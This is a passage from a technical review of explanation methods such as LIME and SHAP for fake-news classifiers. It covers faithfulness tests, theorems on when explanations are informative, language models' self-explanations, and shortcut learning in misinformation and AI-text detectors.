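Nobody can read the true reasons for a verdict off a large neural network, so most tests look for an observable consequence instead. If the highlighted words really drove the verdict, removing them should change it. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, use two common measures based on this idea, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Write *p(x)* for the classifier's probability for its chosen label on the text *x*, and *T* for the words with the highest scores. Then

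$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(T \text{ alone})$$

Higher comprehensiveness is better, because it means that the verdict depended on the highlighted words. For sufficiency, a result near zero is better, because the highlighted words alone then give almost the same output as the whole text. Suppose that an explanation of the following headline highlights "miracle" and "cure":

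| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|
| "Doctors hide miracle cure for diabetes" | 0.92 |
| "Doctors hide for diabetes" | 0.35 |
| "miracle cure" | 0.85 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.57 and sufficiency is 0.07. Both look good, but removing any two words might lower the probability substantially. To interpret the scores, a researcher would also need to measure the drop after removing two words at random.

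As with LIME's altered copies, the classifier may respond to the broken grammar of "Doctors hide for diabetes" as well as to the missing words. If it tends to label garbled text "real", almost any deletion will appear to reveal an important word. If it tends to label garbled text "fake", the probability of "fake" will stay high even after the important words are gone. Sufficiency is at least as vulnerable to this problem, because two isolated words look even less like a headline.

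In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) showed that a classifier can make confident predictions from such fragments. They fine-tuned a model on 467 hospital discharge summaries from patients with kidney stones to predict whether a stay would be longer than the median. They then wrote an artificial medical note and used LIME to make 500 copies with words missing. The classifier assigned a probability above 0.75 of a long stay to 86 copies (17.2%), including one that began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes".

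Miok and colleagues see this as a fundamental flaw in methods that alter the input, but the evidence is ambiguous. An altered copy that keeps the words behind the prediction should score highly even if it is ungrammatical. The high scores are a problem only if the classifier responds differently to the same words in fragments than in proper sentences, which the demonstration did not test.

Judging LIME or SHAP by deletion is also somewhat circular, because the test repeats what the methods already do to calculate their scores. An explanation can therefore score well by describing how the classifier behaves on altered text, even if the classifier behaves differently on natural text. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative that retrains the model with and without the features the explanation ranks highest. Retraining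 lets the model adapt to the altered inputs, but it produces a different model from the one being explained, and outsiders often lack the access needed to do it.

Mihaila and colleagues address the problem by having a language model fill the gaps with fluent alternatives. They report AUROC scores 34% to 135% higher than LIME's. These scores measure how well the highlighted words matched words that human annotators had marked, and the test included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standards, this is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it does not establish that fluent replacements make them more faithful.

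Dasgupta and colleagues propose a measure called consistency, which is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. Measuring it does not require deletion. They prove that LIME is not perfectly consistent but SHAP is, because SHAP's scores and a fixed baseline always add up to the model's output. This guarantee is weak, because a method that gave all the credit to the first word of every headline would also be perfectly consistent if its scores added up in the same way.

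In practice, their framework makes faithfulness depend on the inputs a system receives. They give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which is a reasonable simplification in North America but not in Australia. Similarly, a good result on pandemic headlines from 2020 would not show that the same explanations are faithful for new rumours about another disease.

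### What the experiments found

Early evidence that explanations can be unfaithful to a model came from image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods meant to highlight the pixels behind a prediction. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, until all of them were random. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should change as this happens. The maps from simple gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random. Even an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures that looked like explanations.

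*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the results of this check depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. The 2018 results therefore do not rule out a method for every use. Adebayo and colleagues also did not test LIME or SHAP, whose scores come from the classifier's outputs and so would almost certainly change if the weights became random. Their finding that people can mistake a picture of the input for an explanation of the model is still relevant to highlighted text, because alarming words in a headline stand out to readers regardless of how the classifier uses them.

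In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers tested SHAP on a logistic regression, whose weights they could inspect directly. They trained it on news articles labelled "reliable" or "unreliable" according to the outlet that published them. They then listed the 50 words and phrases with the largest weights and the 50 with the largest average SHAP scores, ignoring signs. Only 18 entries appeared in both lists. SHAP's list left out eight outlet-related entries from the model's top 50, including "ap", "natural news", "breitbart" and "cnn". Of the 32 entries that appeared only in SHAP's list, 20 consisted of function words. One of these, "the", ranked 6,557th by weight.

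Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP may not be suitable for text. But some mismatch is to be expected even if SHAP works perfectly. For a linear model whose features SHAP treats as independent, the score of word *i* is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where *w* is the weight, *x* is the word's value in the article and *x̄* is its average value in the data. The average size of the score therefore depends on how common the word is as well as on its weight. Suppose that the model records only whether a word is present. An outlet name with a weight of 5 that appears in 1% of articles has an average score of about 0.10. An ordinary word with a weight of 0.5 that appears in 40% of articles has an average of 0.24, so it ranks higher despite having a tenth of the weight.

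The same formula explains why Bašić and colleagues found several cases in which a word counted strongly towards "reliable" in one article and towards "unreliable" in another. The score changes sign when the word's value falls below its average, so this can happen with this kind of model, although they call it impossible. The study is therefore weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it first appears, but it does reveal a practical danger. A developer who relied on SHAP's overall ranking to check whether the detector had learned the names of outlets would have missed most of them, and Patel and colleagues use SHAP for this kind of overview.

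Miok and colleagues provide better evidence about LIME on single texts. For 20 discharge summaries, they removed the ten words LIME scored highest, one at a time. The model's confidence fell sharply after the first one or two and changed little after the third or fourth, whereas it fell more gradually when they removed random words. The first few words mattered to the model but the rest added little, so a reader who treats all ten as reasons would be overinterpreting most of them.

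They also complain that LIME often highlighted formatting marks and words such as "no" and "and". After they filtered these out, medical terms such as "blood" and "cystoscopy" ranked highest. The filtered list is more plausible, but it may be less faithful, since a classifier can rely on formatting. If this one did, the odd entries were the most informative part of the explanation, as "Posting" was in the newsgroup experiment.

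Average faithfulness can also hide differences between groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity, or how closely the predictions of an explanation's simple model match those of the original, on four tabular datasets covering income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. LIME's fidelity for the worst-served group was between 0.1 and 21.4 percentage points below its average. The gap was largest for a neural network predicting whether law students from five racial groups would pass the bar exam.

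SHAP had no such gaps when it used every feature, because its scores must add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers restricted it to fewer features, as designers often do to keep explanations readable. Training the explanations to do better on difficult cases narrowed some gaps but did not close them all. Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that these gaps can make a model look fairer or less fair in its explanations than it is. They did not study text, so the size of any gap for a fake-news detector is unknown. Their results are still a reason to measure fidelity separately for posts in different dialects or from different communities.

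Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested whether LIME and SHAP explanations match the behaviour of models that perform about equally well. They trained 85 models to predict house prices and 85 to predict wine quality, then kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. For each explanation, they shifted the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring features by the same amount. The prediction should have responded more to the shift in the highest-scoring feature. For houses, the explanations failed this test in 6% of cases with either method. For wine, whose chemical features are more strongly correlated, they failed in 26% of cases with SHAP and 20% with LIME.

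Across the full rankings, the correlation between a feature's score and its actual effect was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the house data, but only about 0.3 for either on the wine data. Random scores would give a correlation of about zero, so both methods captured some information about the features' actual effects. Yet between 26% and 33% of the features they marked as almost irrelevant still had a noticeable effect on the prediction or the explanation. The study used only tables of numbers, but words in a sentence also depend on one another, which suggests that text may be closer to the more difficult wine data.

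Faithfulness can also change when developers retrain a model. El Kacemi and colleagues trained a classifier of European Court of Human Rights cases with a penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. Accuracy and fairness did not change, but the sufficiency of SHAP's explanations got worse in all five training runs. A version of the penalty with shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The retrained model may have based its predictions on more words, so that the top few no longer sufficed, even if SHAP ranked them as accurately as before. Either way, the change did not show up in the accuracy figures, and a developer who tested the explanations only before retraining would have missed it.

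### What agreement between LIME and SHAP shows

Many developers try several explanation methods and check whether the results match. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree. They paid most attention to whether the methods picked out the same top features and agreed on the direction in which those features pushed the prediction. Twenty-four thought the scores from different methods were not comparable.

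Krishna and colleagues used these interviews to define several measures of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations of the same prediction have in common. They compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

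Disagreement between two explanations does not prove that either is unfaithful. In the two-word example, both sets of scores were correct even though they differed. But someone who doesn't know what each method measures cannot tell a harmless difference from an error.

Conversely, Patel and colleagues infer reliability from agreement on a few words. They report neither an agreement score nor the overlap expected by chance. Chance overlap matters because two random selections of five words from a 20-word headline share 1.25 words on average, a feature agreement of 0.25.

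Patel and colleagues also compare LIME's scores for particular texts with SHAP's summary of the whole dataset, whereas Krishna and colleagues compare explanations of the same prediction. LIME gave more weight to "microchip" and SHAP to "hoax", which Patel and colleagues interpret as a sign that the methods complement each other. The difference may arise only because LIME's scores describe single texts and SHAP's are averaged over many. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the methods' agreement on other words.

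Even a proper comparison would offer limited support, because LIME and SHAP are not independent. If the classifier responds strangely to broken text, both can be wrong in the same way. Agreement with a method that works differently, such as one based on the network's gradients, would be better evidence. Agreement between explanations of different models can also come from the explanation method itself. In Spieker and colleagues' wine experiment, LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly every model, while SHAP's top features differed in about 12% of comparisons. The researchers could not tell whether that feature really dominated or LIME was hiding differences between the models.

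*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. Training for agreement may make the explanations less confusing, but a high agreement score could then reflect the training objective rather than greater faithfulness. Patel and colleagues' result does support the modest claim that the detector is probably sensitive to a few prominent words.

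### Language models' explanations of their own answers

Language models can justify a decision in full sentences. Whether those sentences are more faithful than highlighted words depends largely on which model made the decision. If DistilBERT classifies a headline and a separate language model writes the justification, the language model has no access to DistilBERT's computation. Developers could give it LIME or SHAP scores, but its justification would repeat any errors in them and might add reasons that the scores don't support. Research on self-explanations covers a different case, where the same language model gives both the answer and the explanation.

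Some results are encouraging. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that more plausible explanations tended to be more faithful, and that larger models generally wrote better ones. However, the plausibility ratings came from another language model, GPT-4o, and the paper urges caution because of the small sample.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a more direct test. The researchers asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success and an increase of 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. The edits stayed close to the original text in all settings, so the larger models did not succeed simply by rewriting more of it.

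A fact-checker could make good use of such an explanation. If it says that removing "miracle" would change the model's verdict, the fact-checker can remove the word and run the model again. Passing this test shows only that the model can predict its own behaviour under one kind of change. It does not show that the model reached the original verdict because of that word, and the test cannot check a free-form paragraph about unreliable sources or missing evidence.

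*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls self-explanations "questionably faithful" and argues that existing tests do not suit them. Many tests assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Language models complicate this because the same model can give different answers and explanations when given the same input twice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on these methods, reports that conclusions about faithfulness can vary between tasks and models and calls this an "open validation problem". Developers who want to use a language model's explanations for fake-news verdicts would therefore have to test them on the model and kind of headlines they intend to use, rather than rely on a favourable result from another model or task.

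## Whether explanations are informative about the model

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be uninformative. Suppose a fact-checker asks why a classifier flagged a headline and is told that "the probability of 'fake' was 0.92". This accurately reports the model's output, but the fact-checker already knew it. Günther and colleagues use a similar tautology to argue that an explanation should also help its recipient rule out ways the model might work that the output alone leaves open. They prove that several popular methods fail to do this unless the model is simple.

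### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues treat a model as a function from inputs to outputs. A user usually knows something about it in advance, for example that it belongs to a certain type. Let *F* be the set of all functions that fit this knowledge, and let *f* be the actual model. Once the user sees the output for an input *x*₀, only the functions that give the same output there remain possible. Once the user also sees the explanation, only the functions that would have received the same explanation remain. If *E(g, x₀)* is the explanation a method produces for function *g*, the two sets are

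$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in F : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in F_{\text{predict}} : E(g,x_0) = E(f,x_0)\}$$

The two sets are identical for the tautology. They are also identical if the explanation ignores the model, for example if the software always highlights the longest word in a headline.

Ruling out a few functions is not enough to make an explanation informative. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives a fixed output for each combination of results, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the boundaries where a result changes. A user who learns that the slope at *x*₀ is zero can exclude the trees that have a boundary exactly there, but the remaining trees can behave in practically any way that trees can.

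Günther and colleagues therefore compare how complex the two sets are, using a measure called Rademacher complexity, which captures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Take *n* inputs at random and flip a coin for each to label it +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose outputs match these labels best, and average the quality of the match over many repetitions:

$$R_n(F) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

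Here σ is the coin-flip label, and "sup" denotes the best match. A set with one function has zero complexity, because the coin flips agree and disagree with it equally often on average. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the set contains a function for every possible labelling, the complexity is 1. An explanation is informative if *F*_explain has a strictly lower complexity than *F*_predict.

### A straight line and a line with tiny wiggles

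Suppose a model uses a single number *x*, and the user knows that its output plotted against *x* is a straight line. At *x* = 2 the output is 5. Infinitely many lines pass through that point. If the explanation gives the slope as 3, only the line 3*x* − 1 is left. The complexity falls to zero, and the user can predict the output for every other input.

Now let the model be 3*x* − 1 + 0.001 sin(10,000*x*). The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.001, so the model's graph still looks like a straight line. But its slope is 3 + 10 cos(10,000*x*), which varies between −7 and 13. A user who learned the slope at a point where it is −7 would conclude that the output falls as *x* increases, although it rises over any visible distance.

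Günther and colleagues prove the general result for all differentiable functions that stay within a small distance of a line. One can bend any function in the set inside a tiny interval around *x*₀ to match the slope the explanation gives, without changing the function's output at the *n* sampled inputs. The functions that share the explanation can therefore fit random labels as well as the whole set can. The user would learn much more from the output at a second, distant point. In the example, the outputs at *x* = 2 and *x* = 3 would give the slope of the underlying line to within 0.002.

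### Gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The same pattern holds for four kinds of explanation, including gradients and anchors. A gradient lists the slope for each feature. An anchor consists of a rule, such as "age over 50 and income below 30,000", and the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same label as *x*₀.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
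|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Slopes are limited in size and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Any continuous function, or a decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit, or no closer input has a different label |

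The result for SHAP is the least obvious, because SHAP draws on the model's behaviour across much of the data. But it reduces that behaviour to one score per feature. With 20 features, a SHAP explanation gives 20 equations for more than a million unknown averages, one for each combination of known features. A sufficiently deep tree can fit any labels on a sample of inputs using only tiny regions around those inputs, which leaves the rest of the tree free to produce the required scores. The trees that share an explanation can therefore fit random labels as well as the full set of trees can. The result holds even for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. SHAP recovers each contribution correctly for these models, but if a contribution can change arbitrarily from one age to the next, knowing it at one age doesn't help predict it at another.

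Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP scores can depend on inputs that never occur. In their example, two features are always equal in the data, and changing the model only on inputs where the two differ changes the scores without affecting any real prediction. SHAP's text tool similarly runs the classifier on headlines full of placeholders, so two classifiers that agree on every real headline could still get different SHAP scores.

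Anchors without exceptions and nearest-possible counterfactuals are informative even for very complex models, because each establishes the label of every input in a region. But they are hard to obtain in practice. Counterfactual software usually searches for a nearby input with a different label and does not guarantee that it is the nearest. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) cites proofs that a closely related task, finding a set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, is computationally hard for neural networks.

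### Simple questions that the scores don't settle

People often use an explanation to answer a particular question, for example whether the model is sensitive to a certain feature or whether raising that feature would raise the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine whether people can answer such questions using attributions. Their main theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual input.

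A sufficiently flexible model can provably combine any score for a feature with any behaviour near the input. With a single feature, for example, the SHAP score is the output minus the average output. If the output is 0.70 and the average is 0.50, the score is 0.20 whether the output near this input is rising, falling or flat. Any rule for inferring this behaviour from the score alone is therefore, in the worst case, no better than guessing without the score.

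The worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average performance. For one family of simple polynomials, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction for a quarter to a half of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They found the true answers by varying one feature at a time and recording the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

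The theorem does not apply directly to highlighted words, because it requires features that can take more than a few values, while LIME and SHAP treat a word as either present or absent. Still, a SHAP score can mislead in the same way with only two words. Suppose the probability of "fake" is 0.40 for an empty text, 0.20 for "secret", 0.60 for "cure" and 0.80 for "secret cure". Adding "secret" first lowers the probability by 0.20 and adding it second raises it by 0.20, so its SHAP score is zero. An editor might conclude that the word made no difference, yet deleting it from the full text lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.60. An idealised local LIME fit would give "secret" a score of 0.20, which correctly measures the effect of deleting it.

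Deleting the word and running the classifier again would also show whether the output depends on it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this general approach of deciding exactly what you want to know, then querying the model until you have the answer. Numerical features can require many queries. They calculate that testing whether a fairly smooth model is sensitive to any of ten features could take about 20,000 runs. Testing a single word in a headline takes only one extra run.

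### How far the theorems reach

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. This conclusion is too strong for fake-news detectors.

Their paper deals with tables of numbers. They say the mathematics also applies to other kinds of data, including images, but they did not study text, and their proofs assume inputs that vary continuously. They also prove nothing about LIME, which they treat as an approximation to the gradient. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* supports this approximation by showing that LIME, gradients and a common version of SHAP all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. But LIME's neighbourhood for text is not tiny, because some of the copies it makes of the text are missing most of their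 words.

The core of the argument still applies. A LIME explanation depends on the classifier's outputs for one headline and its fragments. If the classifier could be any function, those outputs would imply nothing about a different headline. A fact-checker who sees "linked" and "warn" highlighted in the report about the blood pressure pill can infer how the classifier handles the next drug warning only by assuming it treats similar headlines similarly.

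That assumption may well be reasonable. A detector such as DistilBERT has a fixed structure, and its developers know how they trained it and how it scored on thousands of test items. These facts exclude most of the wild functions in the proofs. Günther and colleagues themselves cite accurate image classifiers whose slopes change only gradually. But the highlighted words don't reveal whether a particular detector is smooth enough, and high accuracy doesn't establish it, as the line with wiggles shows.

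Their test also gives only a yes or no. An explanation passes if it lowers the complexity by any amount, so even an "informative" explanation may be of little practical use. Simple models call for caution too, because *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features cannot represent some very simple functions in which a single group of correlated features matters. It proposes scoring groups instead.

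A defender could reply that a local explanation is only supposed to account for one decision, not the whole model. An editor can learn something about how the classifier judged "vaccine hoax" from LIME's score for "hoax". Günther and colleagues answer that explanation methods already probe the model on other inputs, so it makes little sense to judge each explanation in isolation. The defender's reply works for an editor who only wants to know why the classifier made one decision, but not if the explanation is supposed to justify using the classifier on thousands of headlines that nobody has examined.

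People may also see many explanations. Günther and colleagues point out that if each explanation in a set is uninformative, so is the whole set, but they also expect that enough explanations should reveal whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Random sampling helps to reconcile these two points. Suppose a developer draws 100 newsgroup messages at random and "Posting" gets the top score in 90 of them. It probably gets the top score in most of the other messages too, however complicated the classifier is. The theorem covers even a classifier that relies on "Posting" only in those 90 messages, but a random sample is very unlikely to include exactly those messages. Test accuracy supports conclusions about unseen headlines in the same way.

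This favours developers, who can draw a random sample whenever they like. A fact-checker working through a ranked queue sees many explanations, but mostly for headlines with high scores. A reader who comes across one warning label has only one explanation. Readers could pool what they see. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) derives limits on how many decisions and explanations a group of users or an outside auditor would need in order to check that a provider's explanations are consistent.

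### What a developer would have to disclose

An explanation is more useful if it comes with a guarantee about nearby inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative if the developer also states a distance from the input within which the gradient changes only slowly. The result holds even if the gradient can change abruptly beyond that distance, provided the gradient's size is limited.

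*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a document that the provider attaches to each explanation. In one example, a model predicts heart disease, and a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP score of −0.22. A doctor might assume that similar patients have similar scores, or that the predicted risk rises with age because older patients have higher scores. Both assumptions can be wrong. In one plotted case, the age scores rise with age among similar patients, but the patient's predicted risk falls when only age increases, because the scores of other features also change.

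The card therefore shows the scores of the 50 most similar patients and the range of changes in the prediction when only age varies. If the range is wide, the doctor should not read the scores as the effect of age. The 2026 paper proves that SHAP scores are informative if they stay within sufficiently small limits across a stated region.

The stability rate is a more direct measure for highlighted words. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use it to test an explanation by starting from the highlighted features alone and adding back a few of the others at random. The rate is the share of these additions that leave the prediction unchanged. In one of their images, the parts that LIME highlighted were enough for the model to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more parts changed the prediction to "coral reef".

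Take the headline "Doctors hide miracle cure for diabetes", with "miracle" and "cure" highlighted. There are 11 ways to add back at most two of the other four words, so a developer could check them all. Longer texts require sampling. To estimate the rate to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, Jin and colleagues show that it is enough to take

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

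samples. For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 runs of the classifier, regardless of the length of the text. That is far fewer than LIME itself uses by default.

A high stability rate still covers only fragments of one headline, so a developer would have to define a wider neighbourhood to support conclusions about other headlines. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) describes how to search for the largest region around an input in which an explanation remains accurate with high probability, using only the model's outputs. These regions are boxes of numerical values, and headlines have no equally natural measure of distance. The developer might instead use a defined set of rewordings, or real headlines on the same subject.

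The disclosure would then need to state only what the score measures, which texts the claim covers and how often the claim held in a random sample of them. For example, a developer might report that in 94% of 738 sampled medical treatment headlines containing "miracle", deleting the word lowered the probability of "fake" by at least 0.20. A fact-checker could use that to predict how the classifier would respond to the next such headline. If the figure were 30%, the fact-checker would know not to generalise from the highlight. Patel and colleagues report no such measurements for "miracle cure" or any other phrase.

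Such a statement would have to be written for a particular method and audience. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their card for SHAP is more technical than the one for counterfactuals, and they have not yet tested whether either card prevents people from misreading explanations.

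## Whether the model's reasons bear on the truth

The argument for deployment depends on the model's reasons helping a person judge its verdict. They can help only if they have something to do with the claim, and a classifier that labels headlines by their wording may have no such reasons to show. A fact-checker might know exactly how a detector will respond to the word "miracle" in the next hundred headlines and still have to find out which of those headlines are true.

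### A faithful explanation of a wrong verdict

The headline "Vaccine contains microchip" is false, and the headline "The vaccine microchip story is a hoax" is true. Suppose a logistic regression on word counts has a constant of −0.8 and weights of 0.4 for "vaccine", 1.6 for "microchip", 1.2 for "hoax" and zero for every other word. The numbers are invented, but Patel and colleagues report all three words as influential in their detector.

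| Headline | Sum of weights and constant | Probability of "fake" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vaccine contains microchip" | −0.8 + 0.4 + 1.6 = 1.2 | 0.77 | Fake |
| "The vaccine microchip story is a hoax" | −0.8 + 0.4 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.4 | 0.92 | Real |

The model is more confident that the debunking is fake than that the myth is, because "hoax" raises the score regardless of what it refers to. An explanation would highlight "microchip" and "vaccine" in both headlines, plus "hoax" in the debunking, and these choices look sensible. The explanation is faithful because it consists of the model's own weights, and informative because anyone could use those weights to calculate the output for another headline. But an editor who treated the highlights as support for the verdict would wrongly conclude that the debunking is fake, as well as the myth.

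Rudin points out that "explanation" in this field means an account of how a model works, not of how the world works. An editor who asks why a headline is fake usually wants to know about the world, such as what a vaccine contains. A list of influential words describes the model instead, and the difference is easy to miss because both are called explanations.

A neural network such as DistilBERT uses context, so it might learn that "the … story is a hoax" usually introduces a debunking, and then classify this pair correctly. But "The vaccine myocarditis story is a hoax" has the same form and is false, because myocarditis (heart inflammation) is a rare but recognised side effect of some COVID-19 vaccines. To tell the two apart, the network would need information about microchips and myocarditis. It may have learned some during pre-training, but a highlight on "myocarditis" wouldn't show whether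 the network had used a medical fact or only an association between the word and false posts.

Stored knowledge also goes out of date. "No COVID vaccine is available in Britain" was true in June 2020 and false a year later. A classifier that receives only the text gives the claim the same probability on both dates. The word scores are also the same, apart from any random variation in the explanation method, so the explanation can't show that the claim has become false.

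Wording can still be useful evidence. If "miracle cure" appears in 10% of fake headlines and 1% of real ones, finding it in a headline multiplies the odds that it is fake by ten. A fact-checker could reasonably use that to decide what to read first. However, the factor of ten comes from counting labelled headlines and applies only to headlines that resemble them. The phrase's LIME score would be just as high if the classifier had learned the association from a quirk of one dataset, so evidence that "miracle cure" is a good reason must come from outside the explanation.

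### Shortcuts in misinformation detectors

Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with what the label is meant to capture. The word "Posting" was a shortcut in the newsgroup classifier from the LIME paper. Shortcuts are hard to notice because they raise accuracy on any test data from the same source. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a study of neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders instead of signs of disease.

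González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, used SHAP to look for shortcuts in a detector of false COVID-19 posts. The detector's macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) was 98.41 out of 100. SHAP showed that the detector gave weight to "$" and "URL", the remains of a placeholder for web links, and to words such as "southern" and "cdc". The researchers removed links, emoticons, hashtags and user names, then retrained the model. Its score fell only to 97.80, but a second round of SHAP scores showed that it relied on names, including "Rwanda", "Tanzania" and "Netflix". Such names were rare in the data, and some appeared mostly under one label. They then replaced every name with its category, such as person or location, and retrained the model again, and its score fell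 to 96.34.

They then applied the same cleaning to three collections of COVID-19 tweets, training on each in turn and testing on all three. The table gives the F1 scores before and after cleaning:

| Training data | Tested on Constraint | Tested on CTF | Tested on COVID-19 Fake News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 98.5 → 97.0 | 31.5 → 54.0 | 55.0 → 59.0 |
| CTF | 26.1 → 66.3 | 96.5 → 96.5 | 31.0 → 41.9 |
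| COVID-19 Fake News | 25.4 → 66.7 | 54.2 → 52.9 | 99.1 → 90.3 |

A developer who tested each detector only on its own collection would have thought all three nearly perfect. On the other collections, which cover the same subject on the same platform, the average score before cleaning was 37. Two of the scores on Constraint, 25.4 and 26.1, were lower than a detector would get by giving every post the same label (about 33). Perhaps a cue such as links marked true posts in one collection and false posts in another. A mismatch in how the collections code their labels could also have caused these low scores.

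Cleaning improved five of the six results on unfamiliar collections and raised their average to 57. It is unclear how much SHAP contributed, because the study did not include a comparison with cleaning chosen without it. Many developers routinely remove links. Patel and colleagues removed links, emojis and special characters, but they do not describe removing names. They may also have trained on some of the same posts, since they cite the Constraint collection for their COVID-19 data in one place and a different collection in another.

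### The same failure in detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text predict authorship instead of truth, but developers build them in much the same way. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the two models in the Patel study. They tested the resulting detectors on 1,199 news articles by people and 3,597 articles that language models wrote in the style of local news. A RoBERTa detector trained on question-and-answer texts wrongly flagged 520 of the human articles (43%) as AI-written. A DistilBERT detector trained on the same texts wrongly flagged only one but missed 1,950 of the AI-written articles (54%).

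The threshold was part of the problem. A third detector, RoBERTa trained on a more varied collection, missed 1,877 of the AI-written articles, yet its AUROC of 0.995 means it ranked the articles almost perfectly. A lower threshold would have caught far more of the AI-written ones. A lower threshold would not have fixed the RoBERTa detector with 520 false alarms, whose AUROC was 0.81. Morloher and colleagues also tested the detector with the more varied training on introductions to Wikipedia articles, where it wrongly flagged 339 of 2,000 human texts (17%).

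SHAP gave some clues to what these detectors had learned. The words "If", "interested" and "questions" were among those that counted most towards "AI" in news articles, which the researchers attribute to chatbots often ending with an offer of help. A detector classified one AI-written story about a trial as human-written largely because it contained specific names, such as "Mesa County Courthouse" and "Thomas Biggs". A misinformation detector with the same tendency would be easy to fool, since anyone can add precise names to a fabricated story.

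Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, built detectors from 30 measurable features of a text, such as its number of paragraphs and the variety of its vocabulary. One detector, an ensemble of decision trees, had an F1 score of 96.94 on the benchmark it was trained for and 67.23 on another. SHAP showed that the detectors for the two benchmarks relied on different features. The number of paragraphs was the most important feature for the second benchmark, where correctly classified AI-written texts had a median of one paragraph and correctly classified human texts had a median of 17.

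People who wrote a single paragraph were therefore at risk of having their work flagged as AI-written. The detector flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in the sample (74%). Its F1 score on the benchmark was still about 0.80, because F1 is calculated without the number of human texts a detector correctly passes.

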